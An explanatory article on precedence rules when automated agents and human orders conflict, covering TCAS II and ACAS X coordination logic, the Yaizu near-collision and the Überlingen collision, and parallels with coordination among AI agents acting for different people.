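# Precedence rules when automated agents and human commands disagree

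## The problem and the terms needed to follow it

A precedence rule determines which of two conflicting orders takes effect. Such a rule is most clearly needed when several automated systems have coordinated a plan and a person, who may know nothing about it, orders one of them to do something else. Obeying the order disrupts a plan that the other systems are still carrying out, while refusing it takes away some of the control over machines that people generally want to keep. Aviation has the longest experience of such conflicts. Collision-avoidance computers entered full-time airline service in the United States in June 1990, according to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the record since then includes accidents, simulation studies and written rules. Designers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems now face a similar problem.

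In a typical case, two airliners are converging at the same height. Each carries TCAS II, a computer that tracks nearby aircraft by radio and directs its crew to climb or descend when a collision looks close. The two computers exchange messages so that one crew is instructed to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller, who usually cannot see these instructions on screen, also notices the convergence and radios the crew instructed to climb, ordering it to descend. If that crew obeys the controller, both aircraft descend. Each order is reasonable on its own, since descending would make sense if the other aircraft stayed level, and climbing makes sense because the other aircraft is descending. A collision of this kind killed 71 people over Überlingen, in southern Germany, in July 2002. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* sets out the sequence almost second by second.

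### Agents, joint plans and departures from them

An agent is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with some independence. TCAS II fits this definition only loosely, because it chooses a manoeuvre but a pilot has to fly it.

A joint plan is a set of actions, one for each agent, that works only if each agent does its part. The climb and the descent in the example make up a joint plan. Saying that the two computers "agreed" on it can mislead, because they do not negotiate. Each computer only announces its intended action. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from the European organisation for air traffic management, warns that even the usual term, "coordination", may mislead for the same reason.

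Unilateral departure means that one party leaves the joint plan while the others continue to follow it. The degree of departure matters. If a crew told to climb stays level instead, the other aircraft's descent may still separate the two, but if the crew descends, it counteracts the separation that the other crew's descent would create.

An override is a human command that replaces or stops what an automated agent would otherwise do or advise. It need not be deliberate. The controller in the example is just trying to keep two aircraft apart, as usual, and isn't thinking about overruling a computer.

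Precedence rules also exist outside aviation. On the road, a police officer's hand signal commonly outranks the traffic light. This is another example of fixed precedence, a precedence rule that people set in advance and that does not depend on anyone's judgement at the time. "Follow whichever order seems safer" is a precedence rule too, but it is not fixed because it depends on judgement, and two people applying it to the same situation could easily follow different orders.

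### The layers that keep aircraft apart

TCAS II belongs to the last of three layers of protection in a scheme from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards. EUROCONTROL describes the scheme in some detail.

Airspace designers first lay out routes that keep traffic apart, and traffic managers regulate the flow so that no controller has too many aircraft at once. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of such planning, in which eastbound aircraft fly at odd altitudes and westbound aircraft at even ones. Planning cannot remove every conflict, so a controller watches the traffic and radios instructions about height, heading and vertical speed to keep aircraft at least a prescribed minimum distance apart. Collision avoidance is for when both planning and the controller's separation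 of traffic have failed. The controller still does part of this work, with help from a ground-based alarm called the short-term conflict alert. The pilots do the rest by looking out of the window and responding to TCAS II.

The layers are meant to act one after another, but in practice they overlap, which causes problems. When a European crew receives a manoeuvre instruction from the computer, the aircraft are still at least the prescribed distance apart in more than two-thirds of cases, so the controller may have no reason to think anything is wrong. The ground alarm ought to sound at least 30 seconds before the computer's first instruction, but EUROCONTROL reports that it sometimes sounds much later, occasionally even after the instruction. A controller and a pair of computers can therefore be working on the same two aircraft within the same half-minute.

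Engineers deliberately made TCAS II independent of air traffic control. After two collisions in California, over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos in 1986, US authorities required large aircraft to carry a system that would operate in parallel with air traffic control and give its guidance directly to crews, as Katz and colleagues recount. This independence makes sense because a backup that waited for the controller's approval would fail whenever the controller did. But it also means that TCAS II takes no account of the controller's orders, and the controller may not know what TCAS II has advised until a pilot reports it.

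### One pilot, two orders

TCAS II gives the crew two kinds of alert. The milder is the traffic advisory (TA), which the European Union (2025) defines as an indication that the proximity of another aircraft is a potential threat. It typically comes 20 to 48 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. A synthetic voice announces "Traffic, traffic", and the crew looks for the other aircraft and prepares for the stronger alert that may follow, but must not manoeuvre.

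A resolution advisory (RA) may follow, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point. An RA is an instruction to climb, descend, level off or hold a vertical rate, and the crew should begin to respond within five seconds. TCAS II never issues instructions to turn. An RA's sense is its direction, upward or downward, and two RAs of opposite sense in the same encounter are complementary. International standards call this kind of system ACAS II, and TCAS II is the version most airliners carry.

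Complementary RAs are less common than single ones. According to EUROCONTROL, 80% of encounters involving TCAS aircraft produce an RA in only one of the two aircraft, and 16% produce one in both. In the remaining 4%, the other aircraft has no TCAS. Often the first crew's prompt response removes the need for a second RA. A controller's contrary order will therefore conflict more often with a single RA than with a coordinated pair, though a second RA can follow if the first crew does not respond.

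An RA is advice to a person, though it is firmly worded. On most aircraft the pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by hand, and the FAA points out that adequate separation depends on the pilot giving the response assumed in the computer's logic. Airbus has built a function that lets the autopilot fly the RA. About a third of A330s and a slightly smaller share of the A320 family were flying with it in September 2021. Crews of these aircraft may still choose to fly the manoeuvre by hand.

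Pilots must ordinarily follow the controller's orders too. Under *§ 91.123 Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions*, in the US federal regulations (eCFR), a pilot who has a clearance (the controller's authorisation to fly in a particular way) may deviate from it only with an amended clearance, in an emergency, or in response to an RA. The pilot-in-command keeps final responsibility. Under *SERA.3201 General*, in the rulebook of Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, nothing else in the regulation relieves the pilot-in-command of the duty to take whatever action will best avert a collision.

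The pilot can thus have two orders at once, one from a loudspeaker in the cockpit and one over the radio. At Überlingen, the copilot of the Tupolev airliner objected, "It says 'climb'", and the commander answered, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. EUROCONTROL describes a natural error, which is to assume that a controller who gives a contrary instruction knows the whole situation and has found a better way out. The pilot may be the only person who has heard both orders. A precedence rule in aviation is therefore mainly a rule for pilots, who must apply it within seconds and cannot first find out why the orders differ.

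### Why designers of AI systems meet the same problem

AI agents now write code, book travel and manage shared equipment on people's behalf, and several people's agents often work on the same thing. In *MPAC*, Qian, Fang and Li (2026) use the word "principal" for a person or organisation that an agent acts for and answers to. In their leading example, Alice's agent starts fixing a security bug in two files while Bob's agent reorganises the same two files and a third. Neither Alice nor Bob has authority over the other's agent. They note that the same thing can happen when several residents' agents adjust the heating in one home, or when rival teams' agents divide up a computing cluster. Alice and Bob's case is in one respect harder than the aviation case, because they have no common superior. Two converging aircraft are often under the same controller, who can at least in principle give both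 crews compatible orders.

This can easily become the conflict described at the start. Suppose the two agents have agreed that Alice's will rename a function and Bob's will update every place in the code that uses it. Alice, unaware of this, tells her agent to keep the old name. If her agent complies and Bob's carries on, the program will call a function that does not exist. There is no pilot to weigh the two orders, so Alice's agent has to apply the precedence rule itself, unless some other part of the software does.

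There is some evidence that agents with separate principals can conflict badly. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on 155 pairs of programming requests that two developers might make independently. In 85 of the pairs, the obvious solutions change the same code in incompatible ways, although a solution that satisfies both requests exists. On pairs of this type, a single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requests succeeded 62% of the time. Two such agents working in parallel, each unaware of the other, satisfied both requests only 16% of the time. Across the parallel conditions, in 58% of the failures on these pairs, each agent's work passed its own tests but no way of combining the two passed the joint tests, so lack of skill does not explain most of the failures. Letting the agents message each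 other helped only a little, and some runs failed even after the agents had agreed on a correct design. Nobody countermanded a plan partway through these experiments, so the figures measure how hard it is to maintain a joint plan before any override.

### Three families of answer

Under a human-first rule, the human command always prevails. The rule is attractive because a person may have information that the machines lack, someone has to answer for the outcome, and the rule is easy to teach. The Tupolev's flight operations manual took this approach, describing compliance with the controller's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional instrument. The weakness is that a command to one agent does not change what the others do, so they continue with their parts of a plan that no longer holds.

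A machine-first rule gives priority to the joint plan, and aviation has adopted this rule for TCAS II. The CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires pilots to follow an RA even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction to manoeuvre, unless following it would jeopardise the safety of the aircraft. The manoeuvres are meant to fit together from the start, and nobody needs to consult anyone in the last half-minute. But the plan depends on accurate data. TCAS II, for instance, relies on the altitude that the other aircraft reports, and if that is wrong, a controller who has spotted the error is poorly placed to correct the manoeuvre.

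Human-first and machine-first rules are both forms of fixed precedence. Either can coordinate the parties only if all of them follow it. German investigators found that each crew at Überlingen had followed its own operator's procedures. The Tupolev crew's procedures put the controller first, while the cargo crew's put TCAS first.

Under a joint protocol, the human and machine parties instead exchange messages in an agreed form until they settle on one course, so that a human order changes the plan for everybody and not just for the agent that received it. In the scheme that Qian and colleagues propose, agents declare what they intend before they act, a coordinating program looks for overlaps, and a human decision must be reachable from any state. This seems the most satisfactory answer where there is time for it, but there usually isn't in the cockpit. The investigators of the Überlingen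 collision rejected consulting the controller after an RA because it could leave too little time to get out of the way. When a dispute under the proposed scheme goes unresolved for too long, the software blocks further changes to the disputed material. That delay is acceptable for source code but not for two converging aircraft, so a joint protocol for aircraft would still need a fixed precedence rule to apply when time runs out.

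## Getting the machines to agree on a joint plan

Two aircraft carrying TCAS II form their joint plan in the last minute before their closest approach. Each computer estimates the time left, picks a direction for its own aircraft and sends the other computer a message that limits which direction the other can pick. The crews learn the result when the RA sounds in the cockpit.

### How the computer decides that another aircraft is too close

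TCAS II works in cycles of about a second. It queries nearby aircraft by radio, and each aircraft's transponder replies with its altitude. The delay before the reply gives the straight-line distance between the two aircraft (the slant range), and the change in range over successive replies gives their closing speed. The antenna also estimates the other aircraft's direction, but EUROCONTROL reports that the error, typically no more than 5°, can exceed 30°. That is too inaccurate to base a turn on, which is one reason TCAS II gives only vertical instructions.

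The computer measures danger mainly in time, because a mile is plenty between two slow aircraft and very little between two fast ones. The FAA defines two quantities, both in seconds. Range tau approximates the time until the aircraft would be closest, and vertical tau the time until they would be at the same height:

range tau = slant range in nautical miles ÷ closing speed in knots × 3600

vertical tau = altitude difference in feet ÷ vertical closing speed in feet per minute × 60

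Suppose two airliners at cruising height are closing at 720 knots, or 0.2 nautical miles per second. At 9.6 nautical miles apart, the range tau is 48 seconds, the threshold for a traffic advisory. At 7 nautical miles, it is 7 ÷ 0.2 = 35 seconds, the threshold for a resolution advisory (RA). The crews therefore have 13 seconds between the two alerts.

Longer thresholds give better protection but produce more unnecessary alerts, so TCAS II uses shorter ones at lower altitudes. It also aims for less vertical separation there.

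| Height of own aircraft | Traffic advisory (seconds) | RA (seconds) | Vertical separation sought (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,350 ft above ground | 25 | 15 | 300 |
| 2,350 ft above ground to 5,000 ft | 30 | 20 | 300 |
| 5,000–10,000 ft | 40 | 25 | 350 |
| 10,000–20,000 ft | 45 | 30 | 400 |
| 20,000–42,000 ft | 48 | 35 | 600 |
| Above 42,000 ft | 48 | 35 | 700 |

Range tau alone would miss slow approaches. An aircraft closing on another from behind at 30 knots could come within half a nautical mile while range tau was still a full minute. The actual formula therefore includes a minimum distance, 1.1 nautical miles for an RA at cruising height, inside which the range condition is met however slowly the aircraft are closing. In the 720-knot case, this triggers the RA less than a second earlier.

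An RA also requires that, at cruising height, the aircraft are either within 700 ft of each other vertically or have a vertical tau below a threshold, which is normally 35 seconds but 25 for an aircraft flying level. If one aircraft is descending at 2,000 ft/min towards a level one, and the range condition is already met, the descending crew gets an RA when the vertical gap is about 1,170 ft. The level crew would get one ten seconds later, at about 830 ft. But a prompt crew can stop the descent in about nine seconds, taking five to react and four to level off, so the level crew may never get an RA. EUROCONTROL uses this kind of encounter to explain why single RAs are so much more common than pairs.

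### Choosing a direction and a rate

Once the computer has classed the other aircraft as a threat, it picks the sense of the RA, upward or downward. It projects the other aircraft's present path to the closest point of approach and compares an upward and a downward path for its own aircraft. Both paths assume that the pilot starts to respond within five seconds, accelerates vertically at 0.25 g (a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity) and then holds 1,500 ft/min. For an aircraft in level flight with 35 seconds to go, the predicted climb or descent is about 710 ft. If the pilot responds later or more gently, the aircraft will climb or descend less than predicted.

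The computer normally selects whichever sense gives more separation, but it avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if the alternative still gives enough. Suppose the other aircraft is 300 ft above and descending at 600 ft/min, so that by the closest point it will be about 50 ft below the first aircraft's present height. Climbing would give about 760 ft of separation and descending about 660 ft. TCAS II selects the descent because it avoids a crossing and still gives more than the required 600 ft. If the other aircraft were descending at 1,000 ft/min, a descent would give only about 430 ft, so TCAS II would select the climb despite the crossing.

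Crossing RAs can look wrong to pilots because they seem to direct the aircraft towards the threat. They are also rare. In a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace, EUROCONTROL found three among 1,242 first RAs.

The computer then chooses the strength of the RA, which is how much it changes the aircraft's vertical speed. It selects the mildest instruction that still gives the required separation. Katz and colleagues give the example of a downward RA that must produce 400 ft of separation. The options, from mildest to strongest, are limiting the climb to 500 ft/min, stopping the climb, descending at 1,500 ft/min and descending at 2,500 ft/min. TCAS II issues the first that is enough. In practice, stopping the climb or descent is often enough. "Level off" made up 64% of the first RAs in the European recordings.

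The computer repeats the calculation every second after that. If the aircraft are not separating as predicted, it can strengthen a climb or descent RA to 2,500 ft/min, assuming the pilot will respond within two and a half seconds. If the aircraft gain enough vertical separation before their closest point, it weakens the RA to "level off" so that the crew strays no further than necessary from its assigned height.

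### How one computer's choice restricts the other's

If each computer stopped there, the two could easily choose the same direction. When two aircraft are flying level at exactly the same height, climbing and descending are equally good options for each, and the geometry doesn't determine which aircraft should climb and which should descend.

Each computer that has issued an RA therefore sends a message to the other aircraft at least once a second while the RA lasts. The message is a restriction, sent over Mode S, a data link between transponders. For example, a computer that has chosen a climb sends the equivalent of "do not pass above". The receiving computer records the restriction and does not reply. The restriction covers only direction, so each computer can still choose the strength of its own RA.

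Before choosing a sense, each computer must check whether it has received a restriction. If it has, it takes the opposite sense to the other aircraft's. This is enough in the great majority of encounters, because the two computers usually class each other as threats at slightly different moments. The earlier one chooses from the geometry, just as it would against an aircraft without TCAS, and the later one then takes the opposite sense. The computers also repeat their messages constantly, so losing one need not spoil the plan.

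The check fails when both computers choose in the same second, before either has received the other's choice. Both may then select a climb. If each responded to the clash by reversing, both would switch to a descent and clash again. TCAS II breaks the tie with the Mode S address, a 24-bit number that identifies each aircraft's transponder. The aircraft with the higher address reverses its RA, usually one cycle later, and the aircraft with the lower address keeps its own. The address has no bearing on which aircraft is better placed to climb, but it works as a tie-break because the two numbers differ and both computers can apply the rule without further communication.

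A sound plan may stop working if one of the aircraft manoeuvres unexpectedly. When both aircraft carried TCAS II, early versions could not reverse an RA in response to such a manoeuvre. Version 7.0, which the US standards body approved in 1997, allowed these reversals with two limits. Only the aircraft with the lower address may start one, and the other must then reverse to match. Only one reversal based on geometry can take place in an encounter.

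The first limit prevents the computers from overriding each other. They measure the encounter separately, so one might calculate that the plan should be reversed just as the other calculates that it should stand. If both could start a reversal, each could keep undoing the other's changes. Allowing only one computer to start a reversal ensures that there is always a single current plan.

The limit of one reversal stops that initiator from repeatedly reversing its order as new measurements arrive. A pilot climbing at 1,500 ft/min who is ordered to descend at the same rate needs about seven seconds to reach that rate, even with the quicker response that TCAS II's design assumes at this stage. Two or three reversals could use up most of the time available and leave the aircraft close to where they started.

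Under these limits, the computer with the higher address has to wait for the other to act, even if it is the first to detect that the plan is failing, and the plan can be reversed only once. Version 7.1 added an exception to the address rule after the reversal logic failed in service. Reversals of any kind are uncommon. About one in six of the first RAs in the European recordings led to another RA, and EUROCONTROL counted only five reversals among these.

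### Why one aircraft leads and the other follows

Engineers call this arrangement leader-follower coordination. One party chooses what is best from its own position, and the other picks the best of the choices that remain. The alternative would be a globally optimal joint choice, in which the computers compare every possible pair of manoeuvres and select the one that works best for the two aircraft together.

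The computer that chooses first may well miss the best pair of maneuvers. For example, suppose one aircraft is flying level at cruising height and another is 500 ft above it, descending at 1,500 ft/min, 35 seconds before their closest approach. The level aircraft's computer chooses first. It projects the other's descent and finds that descending would leave about 340 ft between them, while climbing would leave about 1,090 ft. Since 340 ft is too little, it selects a climb that crosses the other's altitude. The other computer must then choose a downward sense, so its aircraft keeps descending. If the descending aircraft had climbed and the level one had descended, they would have ended up about 1,680 ft apart without crossing altitudes.

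The joint choice gives nearly 600 ft more separation, but only if the second crew reverses its descent. If that crew keeps descending, because it gets no RA or does not follow it, the joint choice leaves only 340 ft. The leader's choice gives 1,090 ft without any change of course by the second aircraft, though the leader's crew must climb and the other aircraft must keep descending. This requires a new action from only one crew, and 1,090 ft is already far more than the 600 ft that TCAS II needs. The extra separation would be worth little compared with the added dependence on a second person.

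Leader-follower coordination also suits aircraft for practical reasons. Two computers could find the same joint optimum independently only if they had the same data and compatible software, and both vary between aircraft. About a quarter of the aircraft recorded by European radars reported their height in steps of 100 ft, while newer equipment uses steps of 25 ft. Aircraft in US airspace may still use any of three versions of TCAS II. When two pairs of manoeuvres are almost equally good, a small difference in the data could lead each computer to choose a different pair, and both aircraft could then move in the same direction. The computers could prevent this by exchanging proposals until they agreed, but that would take time and add traffic to radio frequencies that air traffic control also uses. A one-way restriction on direction keeps the aircraft from moving in the same direction without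 this exchange.

The scheme works less well with three or more aircraft. The computers still coordinate in pairs, and EUROCONTROL acknowledges that the resulting RA may not give the desired separation from every threat. Such encounters account for less than 1% of RAs, so there has been little practical reason to develop a way for larger groups to choose jointly.

### ACAS X and its version for drones

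Engineers wrote the logic of TCAS II as a long list of rules, which made it hard to improve. Katz and colleagues explain that changing a single rule or threshold can affect collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are difficult to predict, so even small changes need extensive analysis. The FAA has funded a successor, ACAS X, since 2009.

The designers of ACAS X started from a statistical model of how encounters develop and assigned penalties to undesirable outcomes such as collisions, unnecessary alerts and reversals. They then used dynamic programming, a method for finding the best sequence of decisions under uncertainty, to calculate the expected penalty for each possible advisory in each situation, and stored the results in a table. In flight, the computer estimates the possible positions and speeds of the two aircraft, looks up the penalties and selects the option with the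 lowest, which may be to issue no advisory. Tau is still one of the quantities used to find the right place in the table, along with the relative altitude, the two vertical speeds and the current RA.

ACAS X keeps leader-follower coordination, partly because any successor to TCAS II must work with the at least 25,000 aircraft that carry it. Choosing advisories jointly would also complicate the table, which would need a value for each pair of advisories instead of each single one. In ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, the logic penalizes some advisories based on the state of coordination with the other aircraft. The address rule remains, but an ACAS Xa aircraft with the higher address may start a reversal if the other aircraft has not yet issued an RA. As a result, an encounter can, rarely, include two reversals based on geometry.

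ACAS Xu is for larger drones with a remote pilot. Many of these cannot climb as quickly as an airliner, so ACAS Xu requires a climb rate of only 1,000 ft/min, compared with 1,500 for TCAS II. To compensate, it also gives instructions to turn, which it can base on better position data than TCAS II has. This data includes satellite positions that other aircraft broadcast and, in some cases, data from the drone's own radar. ACAS Xu can also fly the manoeuvre automatically, with an option for the remote pilot to override it.

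Turns need a separate coordination table. Two aircraft generally separate if one goes up and the other goes down, but whether turns separate them depends on how they are placed. Two aircraft meeting head-on move apart if both turn right, whereas two flying side by side in the same direction move apart only if they turn opposite ways. An ACAS Xu message therefore has independent vertical and horizontal parts, which show whether the drone intends to pass above or below the other aircraft and whether it intends to pass to the left or right. The two instructions are calculated separately, and either can reverse without the other. When both apply, the pilot receives a combined instruction, such as to turn left and climb. When the other aircraft uses TCAS II or ACAS Xa, which cannot order turns, ACAS Xu coordinates only the vertical part.

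Mixing different systems can undermine the older rules. EUROCAE, the European body that sets standards for aviation equipment, addressed this in its *Minimum Aviation System Performance Standards (MASPS) for the Interoperability of Airborne Collision* (2020), which classes systems as "senior", "junior" or "peer" for coordination. Under the address rule, a TCAS II aircraft cannot start a reversal if the senior system it faces has the lower address. If that senior system handles only turns, neither system can reverse the TCAS II aircraft's RA. EUROCAE therefore requires any senior system that queries transponders to be able to calculate vertical manoeuvres. A junior system must also be able to announce its status, because otherwise the coordination rules fail.

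ACAS sXu, the version for small drones, does not coordinate with airliners. These drones carry no transponder, so an airliner's TCAS II cannot detect them and the drone has to do all the avoiding. Coordination between small drones depends on a direct radio link that was not yet available in April 2025.

Regulators accepted ACAS Xa before aircraft in Europe were flying with it. In March 2022, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) notified states that it had decided to add ACAS Xa to the international standard, according to its *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022), and that November ACAS Xa became an accepted alternative to TCAS II. An EU regulation (2025) lets larger turbine-powered aeroplanes carry either system, though its requirement does not cover unmanned aircraft. In April 2025, EUROCONTROL could not say when the first ACAS Xa aircraft would fly in Europe, because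 some components still needed approval and manufacturers' supply was uncertain. ACAS Xu had a published technical standard but no approval for European airspace. Katz and colleagues (2025) still describe TCAS as the mandated system and ACAS X as the next generation, so most airliners in 2026 almost certainly still rely on TCAS II.

### The controller takes no part

The computers on the two aircraft settle the plan by exchanging messages with each other, without involving the controller. They also transmit RAs to the ground, but the controller cannot send back a preferred direction. TCAS II also does not account for the pilot's intentions or the flight management computer's settings.

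The designers did provide one channel from the ground: a radar station could in principle change TCAS II's sensitivity level, which determines the alert thresholds. One level suppresses RAs altogether, so the ground could have switched them off, but it could not have told an aircraft to descend instead of climb. The FAA notes that pilots, controllers and the agency itself had not agreed on the channel's use. According to EUROCONTROL, nobody ever put it into service, mainly because it was complex and the ground radars and procedures it needed did not exist. ACAS Xa no longer includes it.

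A controller's order can therefore affect the computers only through the movement of the aircraft. If a crew with a climb RA obeys an order to descend, its computer will keep transmitting "do not pass above" every second, holding the other computer to a downward RA, unless the computers reverse the plan.

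## Finding how conflicting orders arise

A controller's order and a resolution advisory (RA) usually conflict because both respond to the same convergence between aircraft. A controller who notices the convergence late gives an order in the last minute before the aircraft would meet, when their collision-avoidance computers are also choosing RAs. Investigators have reconstructed two such conflicts in detail, one off Japan in January 2001 and the other over Überlingen in July 2002.

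### Yaizu, 31 January 2001

Japan Airlines Flight 907, a Boeing 747 with 427 people aboard, was climbing away from Tokyo towards 39,000 ft. Japan Airlines Flight 958, a DC-10 with 250 aboard, was cruising towards Tokyo at 37,000 ft. At Tokyo's control centre, a trainee was speaking to both aircraft under a supervisor. Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission found that both controllers had forgotten the DC-10 by the time the aircraft converged near the city of Yaizu.

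The Commission traced the lapse to fairly ordinary distractions. When the DC-10's crew first called, the trainee was preoccupied with an American Airlines flight that was not answering, and he had spoken seconds earlier to another Japan Airlines flight, 952. In a later lull, the supervisor went over the trainee's work with him, and neither rechecked the traffic on the screen. The conflict alert should have appeared three minutes before the aircraft lost their prescribed separation. The software did not allow for turns, and the 747 was turning left over Yaizu, so the alert came about two and a half minutes late, at 15:54:15, less than a minute before the aircraft passed each other.

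The trainee decided to send the DC-10 down to 35,000 ft, but at 15:54:27 he mistakenly gave the order to Flight 907, the 747. The 747's crew read it back with their own flight number, and neither controller noticed the mistake. The DC-10's crew received a descend RA at 15:54:34, and the 747's crew received a climb RA one second later. The order the trainee meant to give would have agreed with both RAs, so the contradiction came from the wrong flight number.

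The 747's captain had already disconnected the autopilot and begun to reduce thrust, and he went ahead with the descent. The Commission says he did so because he found it hard to change an action he had started, assumed that the controller knew about all the traffic, could see the DC-10, and doubted that the 747 could climb well at that height. The first reason needs qualifying, because the recordings show that the 747 was still rising when the climb RA sounded and did not begin to lose height until eight seconds later, at 15:54:43. To climb, the captain would have had to restore thrust and raise the nose, but the aircraft was not yet descending. His doubt about climbing came at least partly from a gap in training. That May, Japan Airlines told its crews that an aircraft can climb even at high altitude by trading speed for height.

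The DC-10's crew followed their RA, so both aircraft were descending. For 20 seconds their recorded heights stayed within 200 ft of each other. The trainee controller twice ordered the DC-10 to turn, but its captain recalled no instruction from the ground. The supervisor took over the radio and told Flight 957 to descend, though there was no such flight in the area. At 15:55:02 she ordered the 747 to climb. This matched the instruction from the 747's computer, but the crew did not respond.

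Both crews finally flew by eye, each against its RA. The 747's captain pushed the nose down further to pass underneath, while the DC-10's pilots pulled up. Without speaking to each other, they had in effect swapped the directions the computers had assigned. The aircraft passed at about 15:55:11. The 747's captain put the vertical gap at about 10 m, while the investigators estimated 20 to 60 m, with 105 to 165 m between the aircraft horizontally. The 747's final dive threw people and drinks trolleys against the cabin ceiling, injuring 100 people, nine of them seriously. Nobody on the DC-10 was hurt.

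In its final report, dated 12 July 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision, the Commission asked ICAO to state explicitly that pilots must follow an RA over a controller's contrary order. Fullbrook (2002), reporting on the request, noted that the Japanese incident closely resembled the German collision.

Some of the warning had been public for a year. According to The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001), the investigators' interim report in June 2001 attributed the incident to communication mix-ups and to flying against the automatic warning. But its recommendations went to the Japanese government and, on this point, called only for a study of how pilots react to RAs. Japan Airlines ordered its crews in September 2001 to comply with RAs immediately, but airlines in other countries had no obligation to do the same.

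### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

Investigators from the BFU, Germany's federal bureau for aircraft accident investigation, had recordings from both cockpits and the control centre and could time most events to the second. Their account is in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

A Tupolev Tu-154M was flying west from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people aboard, and a Boeing 757 was flying north from Bergamo to Brussels with cargo and two pilots. The night was dark, with good visibility. Both aircraft were at 36,000 ft on paths that crossed at a right angle. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both, and had cleared the Boeing to climb to that height nine minutes before the aircraft collided.

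The Tupolev's crew noticed the Boeing on their TCAS display about two and a half minutes before the collision and discussed where it was. The Boeing's copilot handed over the controls and went to the lavatory about a minute before the collision. The FAA suggests that the Boeing's crew had not detected the other aircraft, possibly because they had set their display to a short range.

| Time (UTC) | Zurich controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
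|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | At work on another flight | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | Orders the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 ft | Instructor tells the pilot flying to descend | |
| 21:34:56 | Finishes the order | Climb RA; pilot pushes the nose down | Descend RA; captain begins to descend about two seconds later |
| 21:34:59 | | Copilot objects that TCAS has ordered a climb | |
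| 21:35:03 | Repeats the order | Instructor acknowledges it | |
| 21:35:10 | | | RA to increase the descent |
| 21:35:13 | Reports traffic to the right at 36,000 ft | Copilot points out that it is on the left | |
| 21:35:19 | At work on the other flight; does not hear the Boeing | | Reports "TCAS descent" by radio |
| 21:35:24 | | RA to increase the climb; copilot objects again | |
| 21:35:32 | | Collision at 34,890 ft | Collision at 34,890 ft |

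The human order came first, as at Yaizu, but the controller took almost eight seconds to give it, and the climb RA sounded in the same second that he finished. By then the Tupolev's pilot was already pushing the control column forward.

Five men were in the Tupolev's cockpit, and their lines of authority were not entirely clear. The pilot flying sat on the left, supervised by an instructor on the right. The airline's documents listed the pilot flying as pilot-in-command, but the aviation ministry's listed the instructor. The BFU considered the instructor to be in command. The copilot, who sat behind them and had no official function on the flight, said, "It says 'climb'." The instructor answered that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot asked, "Descend?", and no answer was recorded before the controller spoke again.

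The flight data suggest that the pilot may have wavered, though it is hard to be sure what he was thinking. At 21:35:02, six seconds after the RA, he pulled the control column back and the rate of descent stopped increasing. A second later, the controller repeated his order, more urgently, because nobody had acknowledged it. The instructor acknowledged this one at once, and at 21:35:05 the pilot pushed the column forward again. The crew had been silent on the radio while they discussed the RA, so the RA may well have helped cause the second order, which contradicted it.

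The controller's next message made the descent look safer than it was. He told the Tupolev's crew that the Boeing was above them at 36,000 ft, at their two o'clock position, ahead and to the right. It was ahead and to the left, as the crew's display showed, and the height had been correct only until the Boeing began to descend. The controller's radar picture refreshed only once every 12 seconds. Meanwhile, the Tupolev's navigator had said that the Boeing would pass beneath them.

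The Tupolev's TCAS computer recorded both aircraft's heights about every two seconds, in steps of 128 ft. The recorded heights were never more than one step apart until the collision. Both computers strengthened their RAs as the aircraft descended together, but neither reversed the plan. Under the address rule, only the Tupolev's computer could have started a reversal on geometric grounds, because its transponder had the lower address. Its own crew was flying against the plan, and the software then in use did not produce a reversal.

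The Boeing's captain reported the RA 23 seconds after receiving it. He had flown the first part of the manoeuvre alone because the copilot did not return to his seat until about 21:35:10. By the time the captain reported the RA, the controller had moved to another screen and radio frequency. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

### Why the order came so late

The BFU separated immediate causes (acts and omissions in the last minutes) from systemic causes (conditions that had existed for much longer). The two immediate causes were that the controller did not notice in time that the aircraft were losing their prescribed separation, and that the Tupolev's crew continued to descend against an RA. The systemic causes were inconsistent rules for TCAS and two failures by the management of the Swiss air navigation company, Skyguide. Management did not ensure that controllers staffed every open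 workstation all night, and for years it had tolerated one controller resting while the other worked.

The staffing failures help explain why there were two orders. *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (Johnson, 2004) quotes the BFU's calculation that the controller needed to order the descent by 21:33:49 to preserve the prescribed separation. That was almost a minute before the first traffic advisory and a minute before he gave the order. An order given then would probably have left TCAS with no conflict to resolve.

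One of the two controllers on the shift left to rest at about 21:15, when traffic was light, and the lounge was too far away for his colleague to call him without a telephone. Neither knew that a delayed Airbus would soon need guidance into Friedrichshafen, a small airport on Lake Constance. To handle it, the remaining controller had to use a second workstation with its own radar screen and frequency, rolling his chair between the two. Pilots on the two frequencies could not hear each other and sometimes spoke at the same time. Approach work is demanding because even a short delay in giving a heading can leave an aircraft unable to land on that approach. None of the paper strips summarising the flights marked the point where the Tupolev and the Boeing would cross.

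Technicians were also reorganising the computer systems that night. The radar was in a fallback mode, in which the visual conflict alert did not work and the controller had to match aircraft to flight plans himself. In this mode, the centre's manual required a minimum horizontal separation of 7 nautical miles instead of 5. According to later checks, the audible alert still worked. It sounded at 21:35:00, but nobody in the control room heard it. It could not have helped much by then, because the controller had already given his order and did not know that the Boeing was about to descend.

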